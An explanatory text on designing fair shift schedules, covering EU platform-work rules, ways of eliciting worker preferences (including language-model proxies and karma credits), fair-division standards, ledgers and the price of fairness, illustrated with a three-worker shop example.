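A platform might respond to such a ruling by trying to work out why each person was absent. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive 2024/2831*) limits how it can do so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the rules into national law.

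Article 7 lists what the European Union prohibits platforms from doing with automated systems. The right-hand column gives a scheduling example for each prohibition.

| Forbidden | Example |
|---|---|
| Processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state | Judging from a rider's voice how upsetting a night shift was |
| Processing data on private conversations | Searching riders' chats for complaints about nights |
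| Collecting data while the person is neither offering nor doing platform work | Tracking a rider's phone on a day off |
| Predicting whether someone will exercise a fundamental right | Forecasting who will join a strike |
| Inferring ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, emotional state, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Deducing an illness from a pattern of absences |
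| Identifying someone by checking biometric data against a database of other people | Finding out which rider is in a photograph by searching a database of faces |

A platform can't avoid these limits by getting workers to agree. The Directive's preamble states that their consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because refusing may harm their relationship with the platform. One driver in Binns and colleagues' session similarly said that they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

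The list doesn't stop a scheduler from using log-ins, accepted and declined offers, hours and earnings from the time when someone is working or available, as long as the purpose isn't one of the forbidden ones. If a driver never works between Friday evening and Saturday evening, the scheduler can predict that the driver will decline trips then, and it can stop offering them. It can't infer that the driver is religious, so it should store the pattern without an explanation.

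The list doesn't mention parenthood, so Article 7 doesn't by itself stop a platform from guessing that a driver has a young child. General data-protection and discrimination law still apply. A guess based on log-in times would often be wrong, since a student and a parent may both be free only in the mornings.

The Bologna ruling penalises a platform for ignoring workers' reasons for absence, and the Directive forbids it to infer some of those reasons. A platform can respect both by letting workers mark an absence as excused without telling the scheduler why. If a medical certificate needs checking, a person outside the scheduling system can do it and pass on only the result. The platform could also allow everyone a few late cancellations without penalty. Some people would take advantage of this, but the scheduler would not need to sort illness from other reasons.

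These limits apply to platforms that organise work at a customer's request, including work by self-employed people. An ordinary shop that schedules its own staff would probably fall outside them, even in Europe, but its scheduler has less behaviour to learn from. Ana has worked ten Saturday nights that the scheduler assigned her without giving her the chance to decline, so the shop can't tell from them whether she minded each one as much as losing $10 or $100. To find out, it would have to offer her a real choice or ask her.

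## Asking workers what they want

Asking Ana one question could reveal more than ten weekends of records. But answering takes her time, and the question helps the scheduler only if some possible answer would change the schedule.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the scheduler assigns a probability of p = 0.3 to Ana having a child and uses a worker weight of λ = 1. Her expected burden is then $37. The schedule scores 370 − 37 = 333 with Ana on the night shift and 310 with Ben on it, so the scheduler keeps Ana there.

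Suppose the manager asks her first. If she has a child, Ben takes the night and the score rises from 270 to 310; otherwise, nothing changes. Asking has a 30% chance of gaining $40, so it is worth $12 on average.

This is the value of asking, the expected improvement in the schedule from learning a preference before deciding. The general formula is

value of asking = expected score of the best schedule after an answer − expected score of the best schedule without one.

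In the shop, the first term is 0.3 × 310 + 0.7 × 360 = 345 and the second is 333. If the cost of asking is less than the difference of 12, the manager should ask.

Asking is worth nothing when no answer would change the schedule. At λ = 0.5 or below, Ana works the night even if she has a child, so asking her would waste her time. Asking is worth the most when the decision is closest, about $22 at the threshold of p = 56%. Above that threshold, Ben works the night by default, and asking helps when it reveals that Ana has no child, which gains $50. At p = 90%, asking is worth only $5. A scheduler should therefore ask a few questions about close decisions instead of sending everyone a long survey.

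If Ana earns $25 an hour and takes five minutes to answer, her time costs about $2. Her answer may stay true for months. If it holds for ten weekends, that one answer is worth $120.

Fear can be a larger obstacle to honest answers. Ana may expect the manager to mark her as difficult if she says that nights are hard. If she sees a 5% chance of losing $3,000 in future hours this way, her expected loss is $150, which is more than the $100 she would save by missing one night, so she may say she doesn't mind. The manager can reduce this fear by asking everyone the same question at the same time and keeping the answers from whoever decides pay and promotion. It also helps to ask how hard the night is instead of asking about children, since the scheduler doesn't need the reason.

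Workers may also exaggerate. Even if working the night shift costs Ana only $10, she would rather avoid it, and she loses nothing by claiming to have a child. If the scheduler believes every claim, it gains $40 from each true claim that moves her off the night shift but loses $50 from each false one. At p = 0.3, asking does more harm than good if more than about a third of childless workers would make a false claim. Methods of elicitation (asking people for their preferences) differ partly in how they discourage exaggeration.

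### Availability forms and rankings

On an availability form, workers mark the hours when they can't work, and the scheduler treats these as hard constraints. The form doesn't show how strong each preference is, because a hospital appointment and a favourite television programme look the same on it. It is also easy to abuse. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all mark Saturday night as impossible, the shop has no valid schedule. An employer can limit how many hours each person may block without giving a reason. People will then tend to block the hours that matter most to them, so their choices roughly indicate which preferences are strongest.

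One simple way to use workers' rankings of shifts from best to worst is to put the workers in random order and give each in turn their highest-ranked shift among those left. If everyone gets only one shift, this rule is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by lying, because each worker's ranking is used only to choose that worker's shift. But the rule ignores how strong each worker's preferences are, so Ana has a one-in-three chance of coming last and working the night shift, however much she dislikes it.

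People can gain by misreporting their preferences when they take turns choosing several items. Suppose Dana most wants Tuesday off, which nobody else wants, and next most wants Saturday off, which everybody wants. She should ask for Saturday first, because Tuesday will still be available later. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, discuss evidence that a course draft of this kind at Harvard Business School encouraged students to misreport and left them much worse off. They also cite a theorem that when people receive bundles of items, the only strategy-proof rules that leave no mutually beneficial trades are dictatorships, in which one person chooses a whole bundle before the next person chooses anything.

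At many airlines, pilots and cabin crew enter bids each month, such as "weekends off" or "no early starts", in order of importance, and a program builds their schedules in order of seniority. In the simplest version, lying doesn't help, because the program considers each person's bids only when that person's turn comes. Real systems also have to staff every flight, so the program may override junior crew members' bids, and they may ask for a tolerable trip instead of the one they want.

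Seniority prevents managers from playing favourites, and everyone who stays long enough moves up. But it settles conflicts without comparing workers' burdens. If Ana is the newest employee, she works every Saturday night until the shop hires someone else, which may not happen while her child is still young.

### Equal budgets of points

Giving all workers the same number of points lets them express how strong their preferences are. Suppose each worker in the shop has 100 points to spread over the next four Saturday nights, putting more on the nights they most want to avoid. Ben's sister is getting married on the third Saturday, so he puts 85 points on that night and 5 on each of the others. This shows that working the wedding night is 17 times as bad for him as working an ordinary Saturday night.

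It doesn't show whether an ordinary night is as bad for him as for Ana. If every night costs Ana $100 and Chloe $20, both will put 25 points on each night. Equal budgets therefore have the same weakness as rescaling everyone's burdens to the same total.

Workers can also game the points. If Ben expects nobody else to bid much for the third Saturday, he can put 10 points on it and use the other 90 to avoid ordinary nights. His bids then partly reflect what he expects his colleagues to do. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania used to auction courses for points like these. Leftover points are worth nothing after such an auction, but Soumalias and colleagues note that auctions of this type treat them as valuable to students. A student could therefore narrowly lose a course while holding plenty of unspent points.

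Wharton's replacement, Course Match, also uses fake money, but students report values instead of bids, so they don't have to guess the prices. They rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract value for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. The program gives every student nearly the same budget, searches for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, and buys each student the best schedule they can afford.

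People gain less from misreporting their preferences as the number of participants grows. *Strategy-Proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) defines a property that requires honest reporting to be the best strategy for anyone who can't affect the prices, and close to the best for everyone in a large enough market. Course Match has this property, but three workers are too few to make a large market. Ana's report alone could change the price of avoiding Saturday night. A hospital with hundreds of nurses on similar shifts is closer to the large market the theory describes.

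### Credits that carry over between weeks

Another approach is to let workers save their points. In a "karma" system, people bid credits that they can't buy or sell, and the winners' payments go back to the group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each start with 9 credits, and the lowest bidder works the night and receives what the other two bid. If Ana bids 6, Ben 2 and Chloe 1, Chloe works and collects 8 credits. Ana now has 3, Ben has 7 and Chloe has 17, so Chloe can outbid either of them if she needs the next Saturday off. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that designers can adjust the balance between fairness and efficiency by changing how people pay and how the credits return to the group.

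*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, who played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. In each round, the computer paired players at random to compete for a prize and told each one privately how much it was worth to them. A low-urgency prize was always worth 1 point. In some groups, half the prizes were urgent and worth 5 points, and in others, a quarter were urgent and worth 9. Players bid with credits, and the higher bidder won the prize and paid the bid, which the computer shared among the group. Some groups could bid any amount they held, while others could bid only nothing or half their credits.

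If players could declare their urgency without spending karma, everyone would declare it high, and the result would be no better than a coin toss. With karma, the median group scored about 5% more than under random allocation when urgent prizes were common, and about 9% more when they were rare but valuable. One of the 20 groups did slightly worse than random. When Elokda and colleagues ranked players by how much they gained and compared them with simulations, about 90% of players did better than under random allocation and 80% did better than under turn-taking.

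The players still fell well short of the theoretical best, mainly because they bid too much when their urgency was low. Players whose bids were on average within about one credit of the ideal got nearly the full benefit. Restricting players to two possible bids did no detectable harm, which suggests a workplace could keep the system simple. American food banks already use similar credits to bid for donated food.

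Karma works well for needs that change, such as a wedding or an exam. It helps Ana much less if she has a child, because then every Saturday night is bad for her. Multiplying all her burdens by five wouldn't change her best bids, since she still has to divide the same credits among the same nights. If Ana's burden is the same every night, and so is Ben's, they will tend to split the nights evenly, even if each night costs her $100 and him $20. The experiment couldn't test this problem because players competed only against people with the same pattern of urgency.

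In a small shop, two friends could also coordinate their bids against the third worker or pay each other outside the system. A more basic problem is that karma helps people decide when to avoid a burden but can't identify whose burden is larger. A shop could grant extra credits for a lasting need like childcare, but someone would then have to hear the reason and judge it.

### How accurately people can report

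Even honest workers may struggle to put numbers on their preferences. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, tested this before Wharton adopted Course Match. They gave 132 business students ten minutes to rate real courses using the Course Match form. They then asked the students which of two complete schedules they preferred, for several pairs, assuming that comparing two schedules is easier than scoring dozens of courses.

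The students' choices contradicted their ratings in 15.6% of 1,661 comparisons, and about three-quarters of the students contradicted themselves at least once. Most contradictions were minor. Students contradicted their ratings 26% of the time when the ratings implied that two schedules were within 10% of each other, and 7% of the time when the gap was over 50%.

Students had more trouble reporting how strongly they preferred courses than what order they preferred them in. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third and fifth choices, and another contains the second, fourth and sixth. The ranking is enough to show that the first schedule is better. But if one contains the first, fifth and sixth choices and the other the second, third and fourth, the answer depends on how much better each course is than the next. Comparisons that depended on strength were about 16 percentage points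 more likely to produce a contradiction. This is a problem for a scheduler, which can't decide from a ranking alone whether to move Ana.

The form also didn't let students enter preferences about how their classes were spread across the week. There was some evidence that they cared about this, for example about having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday. Similarly, a shift worker may find two nights in a row much worse than two separate nights, and a form that scores shifts one at a time won't record this.

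Students' mistakes reduced the benefits of the new system without eliminating them. Each student received one schedule from Course Match's method and one from the old auction. In direct comparisons, 56 consistently preferred the new schedule and 42 the old one. According to their ratings, the split should have been 79 to 35. The students had no real courses at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Budish designed the method and later acquired a stake in a company that owns the technology. But in Wharton's own surveys, the share of students who called course allocation fair rose from 28% in the auction's last year to 65% in the new system's first.

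Soumalias and colleagues developed a way to correct such mistakes. Students fill in the Course Match form as before, and a machine-learning model for each student estimates how much that student would value any schedule. The student then chooses between two schedules, and the program uses the answer to update the model and pick the next pair. In simulations based on the errors that Budish and Kessler measured, ten such comparisons raised students' average satisfaction by 7% to 11%, and that of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%.

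A staff scheduler could do the same by asking, "Would you rather work two nights this week and none next week, or one in each?" Such questions are easy to answer, but they only compare options for one person. To compare a worker's burden with the shop's sales, the scheduler could include pay in the choice, for example by asking whether Ana would rather work the night for $50 extra or Sunday for no extra pay. If the shop may act on her answer, she has less reason to exaggerate her dislike of the night, because she gives up the $50 if she refuses it.

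### Language models that answer for people

A language model could reduce the work further by letting people describe what they want in their own words. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a language model read one paragraph about a student's preferences and answered about 300 comparison questions on the student's behalf. Its answers were right 72% to 75% of the time, and the resulting schedules were worth 19% to 22% more to students than schedules based on the form alone. Accuracy was only about 60% when the model wasn't asked to reason through the courses step by step.

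However, the students were simulated. A second language model wrote their paragraphs from a list of numerical preferences, so these probably covered the relevant points more reliably than anything a tired employee would write. Courses also had unlimited places, so students did not have to compete for them.

Accuracy of 75% can be enough when a program combines hundreds of answers, because some of the mistakes cancel out, but it is much less useful for a single decision. Suppose a language model answers for Ana and is right 75% of the time, whether or not she has a child. At p = 0.3, following its answer is worth about 25 cents, compared with $12 for an honest answer from Ana. If the model were right 72% of the time, the scheduler would do better to ignore it.

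Other systems build a profile of each worker as people work. *StaffPro* (2025) describes a language-model agent that assigns staff to tasks and estimates their skills and preferences. It labels their preferences for tasks and teammates on a scale from "strong aversion" to "strong preference". Workers can ask to be excused from a task, and a supervisor can then order a new schedule. This at least gives workers a way to correct a wrong profile.

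Some researchers have built "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and compared its predictions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of closeness to the real answers, compared with 74.6% for a model given only basic facts such as age, sex and income, and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between people and their twins, which measures how well the model distinguished between people, averaged 0.20.

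In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split each answer into the average for that question and the person's difference from the average. They explain that a model can seem accurate by predicting the averages, even if it predicts little about how individuals differ. In the shop, such a model might predict that people dislike Saturday nights without predicting that Ana dislikes them more than Ben does.

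A survey asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so that lasting differences between them could be separated from chance. Some of these differences were general, such as a tendency to give high ratings to everything. Most were specific to a question; a person might, for example, mind nights but not early mornings. The language model recovered about a tenth of the lasting question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Longer personal descriptions and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still left most of these differences unexplained, and training the models on human answers made them worse at predicting these differences. Newer models might do better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, likewise warns that low average error doesn't show that a model has captured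 the individual.

Although these studies used survey questions, not shifts, they give a scheduler good reason to use a language model to ask workers questions and record their answers, but not to answer for them. The scheduler should show Ana its summary of her answers and let her correct it before using it.

### Workers who don't answer

Some workers won't reply, however simple the question. They may be busy, may not trust the employer, or may see no point in asking again after earlier requests were refused. The default the scheduler applies to these workers can matter more than the design of the form.

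In the karma experiment, the computer entered a bid of zero for the 23 people who stopped responding. They kept collecting credits but almost never won anything, and they made up much of the worst-off tenth. A shop that treats not responding as "no preference" will make the same mistake and give the worst shifts to people who didn't fill in the form. Soumalias and colleagues use a better default. Their comparison questions are optional, and if a student skips them, the program uses the student's original form.

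For someone who has answered before, the scheduler should start from the last answer and show its date. The results from Ahn and colleagues suggest that an old answer from the same person is better than a language model's guess. For someone who has never answered, it needs an estimate, but the average of those who did answer may be wrong. Suppose 80% of workers without children reply to the survey, but only 40% of parents do because they have less time. If Ana doesn't reply, the probability that she has a child rises from 30% to

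(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56.25%.

That is just above the threshold of 55.6%, so at λ = 1 the scheduler would give Ben the night based on her silence alone. An employer can't know these response rates without following up. It could have a trusted colleague or union representative speak to a random sample of the workers who didn't reply, and use those workers' answers to estimate the burden for the rest.

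The scheduler should also limit how much workers' shifts depend on whether they answer. For example, it could guarantee that nobody will get more than an equal share of nights because they didn't reply. Workers could then keep their reasons private without being assigned extra nights for it.

### Letting the group set the rules

Workers can also help decide how the scheduler uses their answers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that sends surplus food from retailers to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share food more fairly, but this could mean longer drives for volunteers, the same kind of trade-off the shop faced.

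The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation, given facts such as the distance, the local poverty rate and the date of the last delivery. A program learned from these choices how much weight each person gave to each fact. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen eventually chose between their written rules and the learned model, and ten of them chose the learned model. On new questions, the learned models matched people's choices about 83% of the time on average and the written rules about 78%, though the learned models ranged from 56% to 94%.

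Workers' answers could depend on how they are asked. One staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when writing rules, but more to travel time when choosing between cases, because the cases reminded her of daily operations. She kept the version based on the cases. A shop that asks only about abstract principles, or only about specific weekends, might learn only part of what its workers want.

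For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose the shop's workers vote on how to assign Saturday nights:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rotation | Points | Seniority |
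| Ben | Seniority | Rotation | Points |
| Chloe | Points | Rotation | Seniority |

Rotation gets four points, the points system three and seniority two. Rotation wins because nobody ranks it last, although only Ana ranks it first.

*WeBuildAI* applied the combined model to 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients who received the least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the staff's decisions. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, so in this case sharing more fairly didn't reduce efficiency. These results come from a simulation. The staff's decisions also left plenty of room for improvement, because they were uneven partly out of a habit of picking recipients the staff remembered.

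Participants also learned about each other's priorities. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers gave as much weight to recipients' needs. Most participants trusted the charity more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted it less because she saw that the staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most.

On average, the participants gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes because the staff ran the service. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who also knew little about how deliveries worked, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. A shop would make the equivalent mistake if it consulted the managers and a few confident full-time workers but left out part-timers and night staff.

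A workplace also has sharper conflicts than a charity whose supporters share a goal. If the three workers voted each week on who should take the night shift, Ben and Chloe could choose Ana every time. They should vote on general rules instead, preferably before anyone knows who the rules will favour. Legal rights and minimum rest should not be open to a vote. The staff are well placed to decide how to compare their own burdens, such as whether two nights in a row count as more than two separate ones. But the worker weight determines how much the shop gives up for its staff, so the workers and the employer have to negotiate it.

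## Building the schedule with fair-division methods

Once the employer and workers have agreed on a weight and the scheduler has collected what answers it can, it has to decide who works when. Fair division, a field between economics and computer science, studies how to split things among people who value them differently. Part of the field deals with chores, which are items everyone would rather avoid, such as night shifts.

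### Five standards for sharing unwanted shifts

*Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) defines the main fairness standards for chores. The table gives four of them for a group of n workers, along with Pareto efficiency, a standard from economics. The examples assume that each Saturday night costs Ana $100.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
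| Proportionality | Nobody bears more than 1/n of the burden that all the shifts together would place on them | Three nights would cost Ana $300, so one night is within her share. Four would cost her $400, so two nights exceed her share of $133. |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody would rather have a colleague's shifts than their own | With three nights and one each, nobody envies anyone. With four, whoever works two envies the others. |
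| Envy-free up to one item (EF1) | Any envy disappears once the worker sets aside one of their own unwanted shifts | Two nights against one passes, because setting one aside leaves one each. Ten against none fails. |
| Maximin share | Nobody bears more than the heaviest set they would face if they divided the shifts into n sets as evenly as they could | However Ana divides four nights into three sets, one set has at least two, so her limit is $200. |
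| Pareto efficiency | No other schedule makes somebody better off and nobody worse off | Ana works Saturday and Ben works Friday, but each would prefer the other's night. The schedule fails because both gain by swapping. |

Proportionality and envy-freeness are often impossible because shifts can't be divided. If three workers have one night shift to cover between them, whoever works it bears more than a third of the burden and envies the other two. EF1 allows for this, and an EF1 schedule always exists if every worker can work every shift. A schedule that keeps everyone within their maximin share may not exist. The best known guarantee limits each worker's burden to 13/11 of that share, or about 18% above it, and no procedure can guarantee a limit below 31/30 for every group of four workers.

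A Pareto-efficient schedule can be unfair. Giving Ana every night shift is Pareto efficient, because moving any of them would give Ben or Chloe a night they don't want.

### What the scheduler can check

The four fairness standards use only each worker's own view of the shifts. Ana, for example, compares her set of shifts with Ben's by how burdensome the shifts are to her. If every Saturday night is equally bad for her, the scheduler can check EF1 for her by counting nights, whether she puts the burden of each night at $10 or $100.

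When the shifts differ, the scheduler has to ask workers which they prefer. To test envy-freeness, it can ask, "Would you rather have Ben's shifts than yours?" To test EF1, it can follow up with, "Would you still want Ben's shifts if you could drop your own worst shift?" In a group of three, each person answers about two colleagues.

Asking workers which sets of shifts they prefer can't establish that a schedule is proportional. Suppose Ana gets a Friday night, Ben a Saturday night and Chloe a Sunday morning. Ana's burdens from these shifts might be $30, $60 and $10, which makes her own shift less than a third of the total. Or they might be $38, $52 and $10, which makes it more than a third. She would rank every set of these shifts in the same order in both cases, so her answers couldn't distinguish them.

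Ana's maximin share can be worked out from her ranking of sets, but there are about 89,000 ways to divide 12 different shifts among three sets. One swap that both people want is enough to show that a schedule is not Pareto efficient, while confirming that it is efficient requires knowing everyone's preferences over all the alternatives.

A procedure can still guarantee a fairness standard that nobody can check directly. By asking workers only for comparisons, Lin and colleagues find schedules that are proportional once each worker sets aside one shift. For a given number of workers, doubling the number of shifts adds only a fixed number of questions. But some questions compare large sets of shifts, which workers may find hard to judge.

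### An integer program with fairness terms

Integer programming, the traditional method for staff scheduling, can include fairness directly. The designer creates a yes-or-no variable for each worker and shift, then writes the rules as constraints. For example, exactly one person works each Saturday night, nobody starts early after a late finish, and only trained staff lock up. The designer then adds a fairness term to the objective, such as

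sales − λ × expected burden − w × (most nights − fewest nights).

The last term subtracts w dollars for each night of difference between the people with the most and the fewest nights. In a 12-weekend schedule with λ set to 0 to isolate this term, moving one of Ana's nights to Ben and another to Chloe loses $40 + $60 = $100 of sales and narrows the gap by three nights. If w is below $33.33, the program gives Ana all 12 nights, and if w is above that, each person works four. Raising w from $33 to $34 therefore moves eight of Ana's 12 nights to Ben and Chloe, which a manager would probably not expect.

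A hard limit is more predictable. If nobody may work more than six of the 12 nights, every schedule the program produces will meet that limit. But a hard limit may conflict with other rules. If someone who can lock up must work every night, and only Ana knows how, no schedule can meet both rules and the program returns nothing. The employer should decide in advance which limits, other than legal ones, the program may relax.

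A fairness term can also reward making everyone equally unhappy. Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, built a system for a factory that makes car parts such as doors. It excludes workers from jobs for which they lack medical clearance, and it uses questionnaires to score their preferences for the other jobs from 0 to 1. Its fairness score is

1 − 4 × the variance of workers' average preference scores.

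If every worker averages 0.2, the fairness score is a perfect 1, although they all dislike their jobs. If half average 0.6 and half average 0.8, the fairness score is only 0.96. Fairness alone would therefore favor the first outcome, so the system also rewards a high average preference. With equal weights, the second outcome scores 0.7 + 0.96 = 1.66, and the first scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

The system can also weigh workers' experience and how well they cope with the strain of a job, which it estimates from wearable sensors. Nasuta and colleagues compared several settings. Under their simplest search method, assigning people by experience produced average scores of 0.60 for experience and 0.43 for preference. Assigning them by preference produced 0.42 for experience and 0.60 for preference. Weighing experience, preference and strain equally produced 0.52 and 0.57. Compared with assigning by preference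 alone, equal weighting could therefore recover more than half of the lost experience score while lowering the preference score by only 0.03.

Ten industry experts rated the worker assignments 8.47 out of 10 on average, and the machine schedules 8.03. But they were judging proposed plans, and the workers on the production lines might have rated them differently. The published results also list average preferences but not the fairness scores, so they don't show how evenly the system shared out unpopular jobs.

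The factory system plans production first and assigns workers afterwards, because solving both together often failed to produce a workable plan in time. Workers' preferences therefore never delay an order. A shop can't separate these steps so easily, because its sales depend on who works the night.

### Taking turns

Turn-taking, or round-robin, needs much less information. Workers take turns in a fixed order, each picking the remaining shift they mind least, until no shifts are left. They never have to put a number on how much they mind a shift.

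Suppose Ben and Chloe share four holiday shifts and Ben picks first. The table shows their burdens in dollars, which the scheduler never sees.

| Shift | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas Eve | 40 | 50 |
| 26 December | 10 | 20 |
| New Year's Eve | 90 | 60 |
| New Year's Day | 30 | 30 |

Ben takes 26 December, Chloe takes New Year's Day, Ben takes Christmas Eve, and Chloe gets New Year's Eve. Her two shifts cost her $90, while Ben's would cost her $70, so she envies him. Without New Year's Eve, her remaining shift would cost her only $30 and the envy would disappear, as EF1 requires.

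This always works because whenever Chloe picks, she takes the remaining shift she minds least, so it is no worse for her than the one Ben picks next. When she sets aside her last shift, she can pair each of her others with a later pick of Ben's that she minds at least as much.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the burdens of separate shifts simply add up, that people pick honestly, and that anyone can take any shift. The Harvard course draft showed that people who take turns may have reasons not to pick honestly. The guarantee also no longer holds if the scheduler blocks Chloe from taking the shift she minds least because that would break a rest rule or leave a later shift without a trained person. Sometimes no method can restore it, such as when only Ana is qualified to work nights and has to work all of them.

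Turn-taking also doesn't account for sales. An employer can limit lost sales by assigning a few critical shifts separately, but then EF1 applies only to the remaining shifts.

### A market with equal budgets

Wharton's course market gives students nearly equal budgets of fake money and sets prices so that demand matches the number of seats. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) explains why the budgets aren't exactly equal.

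Exactly equal budgets would prevent envy, because any student who preferred another's schedule could have bought it. But suitable prices might not exist. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 points each and both want the only available Saturday night off. If it costs 100 or less, both buy it, and if it costs more, neither can. If Ben has 101 points, a price of 101 lets only him buy it. Ana may then envy Ben, but in theory she would stop if he lost one item from his schedule.

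The method needs another change to handle unwanted shifts. Wharton can leave a course empty if nobody wants it at a price of zero, but the shop has to staff its night shift. It would have to sell time off instead of shifts, so that two of its three workers could buy the night off each Saturday.

The market handles skills and rest rules better than turn-taking does, because the program chooses only among complete schedules that a person is allowed to have. It is weaker on coverage, because the theory guarantees only prices at which demand is close to supply. If you square the number of seats by which each course is over or under and add up the squares, the total is at most kM/2, where M is the number of courses and k is the most that one student can take. With 300 courses and eight per student, the limit is 1,200, which would allow every course to be off by two seats.

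Suppose a hospital ward uses the same method to allocate time off from 42 shifts, with at most ten slots per nurse. The limit on the sum of squared errors is then 210. If two too many nurses were off on every shift, the sum would be 42 × 2² = 168, so the method could allow this. Being two nurses short may be dangerous for a ward, even if two extra students may be acceptable in a class.

Course Match therefore adds two more stages that adjust the result until no course exceeds its maximum size. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) reports that a newer algorithm, already in use, is much faster and matches supply and demand exactly on real course data. According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have replaced bidding with this kind of market. An employer would still need to test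 such a market on its own shifts. The theoretical guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy does not cover a shop as small as three workers.

### A running ledger

A single weekend has one night shift, so any schedule for it is EF1. The unfairness to Ana appears only over many weekends, and a ledger can track it.

Each worker has a points balance that rises when they work an unwanted shift. The next unwanted shift goes to the qualified worker with the lowest balance. If several are tied, the scheduler can choose the one who would sell the most.

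If everyone starts at zero and can work every shift, no two balances ever differ by more than the points for the worst shift, because only the person with the lowest balance gains points. With one point per night, the number of nights any two people have worked never differs by more than one. The nights are then EF1 after every weekend, and the scheduler doesn't need to know anyone's burden.

A ledger can also count shifts worked before it began. If the shop enters the ten nights Ana has already worked, Ben and Chloe work the next 20. The shop then loses $1,000 of sales compared with keeping Ana on nights. Starting everyone at zero would lose about $667 over the same period, so counting Ana's past nights costs the shop about $333. A shop could compromise by giving older points less weight, as in the nurse-scheduling model that penalises recent nights more than earlier ones.

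Ledgers go wrong when people join, leave or can't work certain shifts. If Ben and Chloe have 40 points each, a new colleague who starts at zero gets the next 40 nights. New staff should start at the average balance, and so should people returning from parental leave, who would otherwise make up for the nights they missed. Someone who leaves with a high balance never gets the easier shifts they earned. If Ana is the only person trained for a shift, her balance keeps rising and the ledger can only record what the shop owes her. The shop could pay her extra or train someone else.

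### What fairness costs

The price of fairness is the share of the greatest possible efficiency lost by requiring a fair schedule:

(highest efficiency − efficiency of the fair schedule) / highest efficiency.

With Ana on every night, the shop sells 12 × $370 = $4,440 over 12 weekends. If all three workers do four nights, it sells 4 × ($370 + $330 + $310) = $4,040. The loss is $400, so the price of fairness is 9%. The shop can also choose something in between by limiting how many nights anyone may work:

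| Most nights per person | Nights for Ana, Ben and Chloe | Sales lost | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 0, 0 | $0 | 0% |
| 8 | 8, 4, 0 | $160 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 6, 6, 0 | $240 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 5, 5, 2 | $320 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | $400 | 9.0% |

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced the measure and worked out how high it can go. They defined efficiency as the sum of the benefits to the people sharing the resources, and studied two rules. Max-min fairness helps the worst-off person first. Proportional fairness maximises the product of everyone's benefits, which is alpha-fairness with α = 1. If each person's best possible outcome is worth the same, the price for n people is at most

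1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness, and

1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness.

For three people, these limits are 25% and 17.9%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the second to 16.7%, the lowest possible limit.

A small example reaches losses of both 25% and 16.7%. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each want the same evening off, and it is worth 1 to each of them. The shop can spare Ben and Chloe together, but it can't spare anyone else if Ana is away. Giving Ben and Chloe the evening off produces the highest total value, 2. Under max-min fairness, a coin toss decides between Ana and the other two, so each person's expected value is 1/2 and the expected total is 1.5, a loss of 25%. Under proportional fairness, Ana gets the evening off with probability 1/3 and the other two get it off together with probability 2/3, so the expected total is 5/3, a loss of 16.7%.

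The two limits on efficiency loss rise with the size of the group, reaching 67% and about 47% for ten people. They also rise when some people can gain much more than others, and the loss is greatest when one person can gain a lot and everyone else very little. The limits hold only if something like a lottery makes compromises between schedules possible. Otherwise, the loss can approach 100% even for two people.

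These limits don't apply to the shop's 9%, because the shop measures efficiency in its own sales. If Ana sold $1,000 on a Saturday night instead of $160, sharing the nights equally would cost the shop 49% of its sales. An employer therefore has to calculate the price from its own figures, as in the table above.

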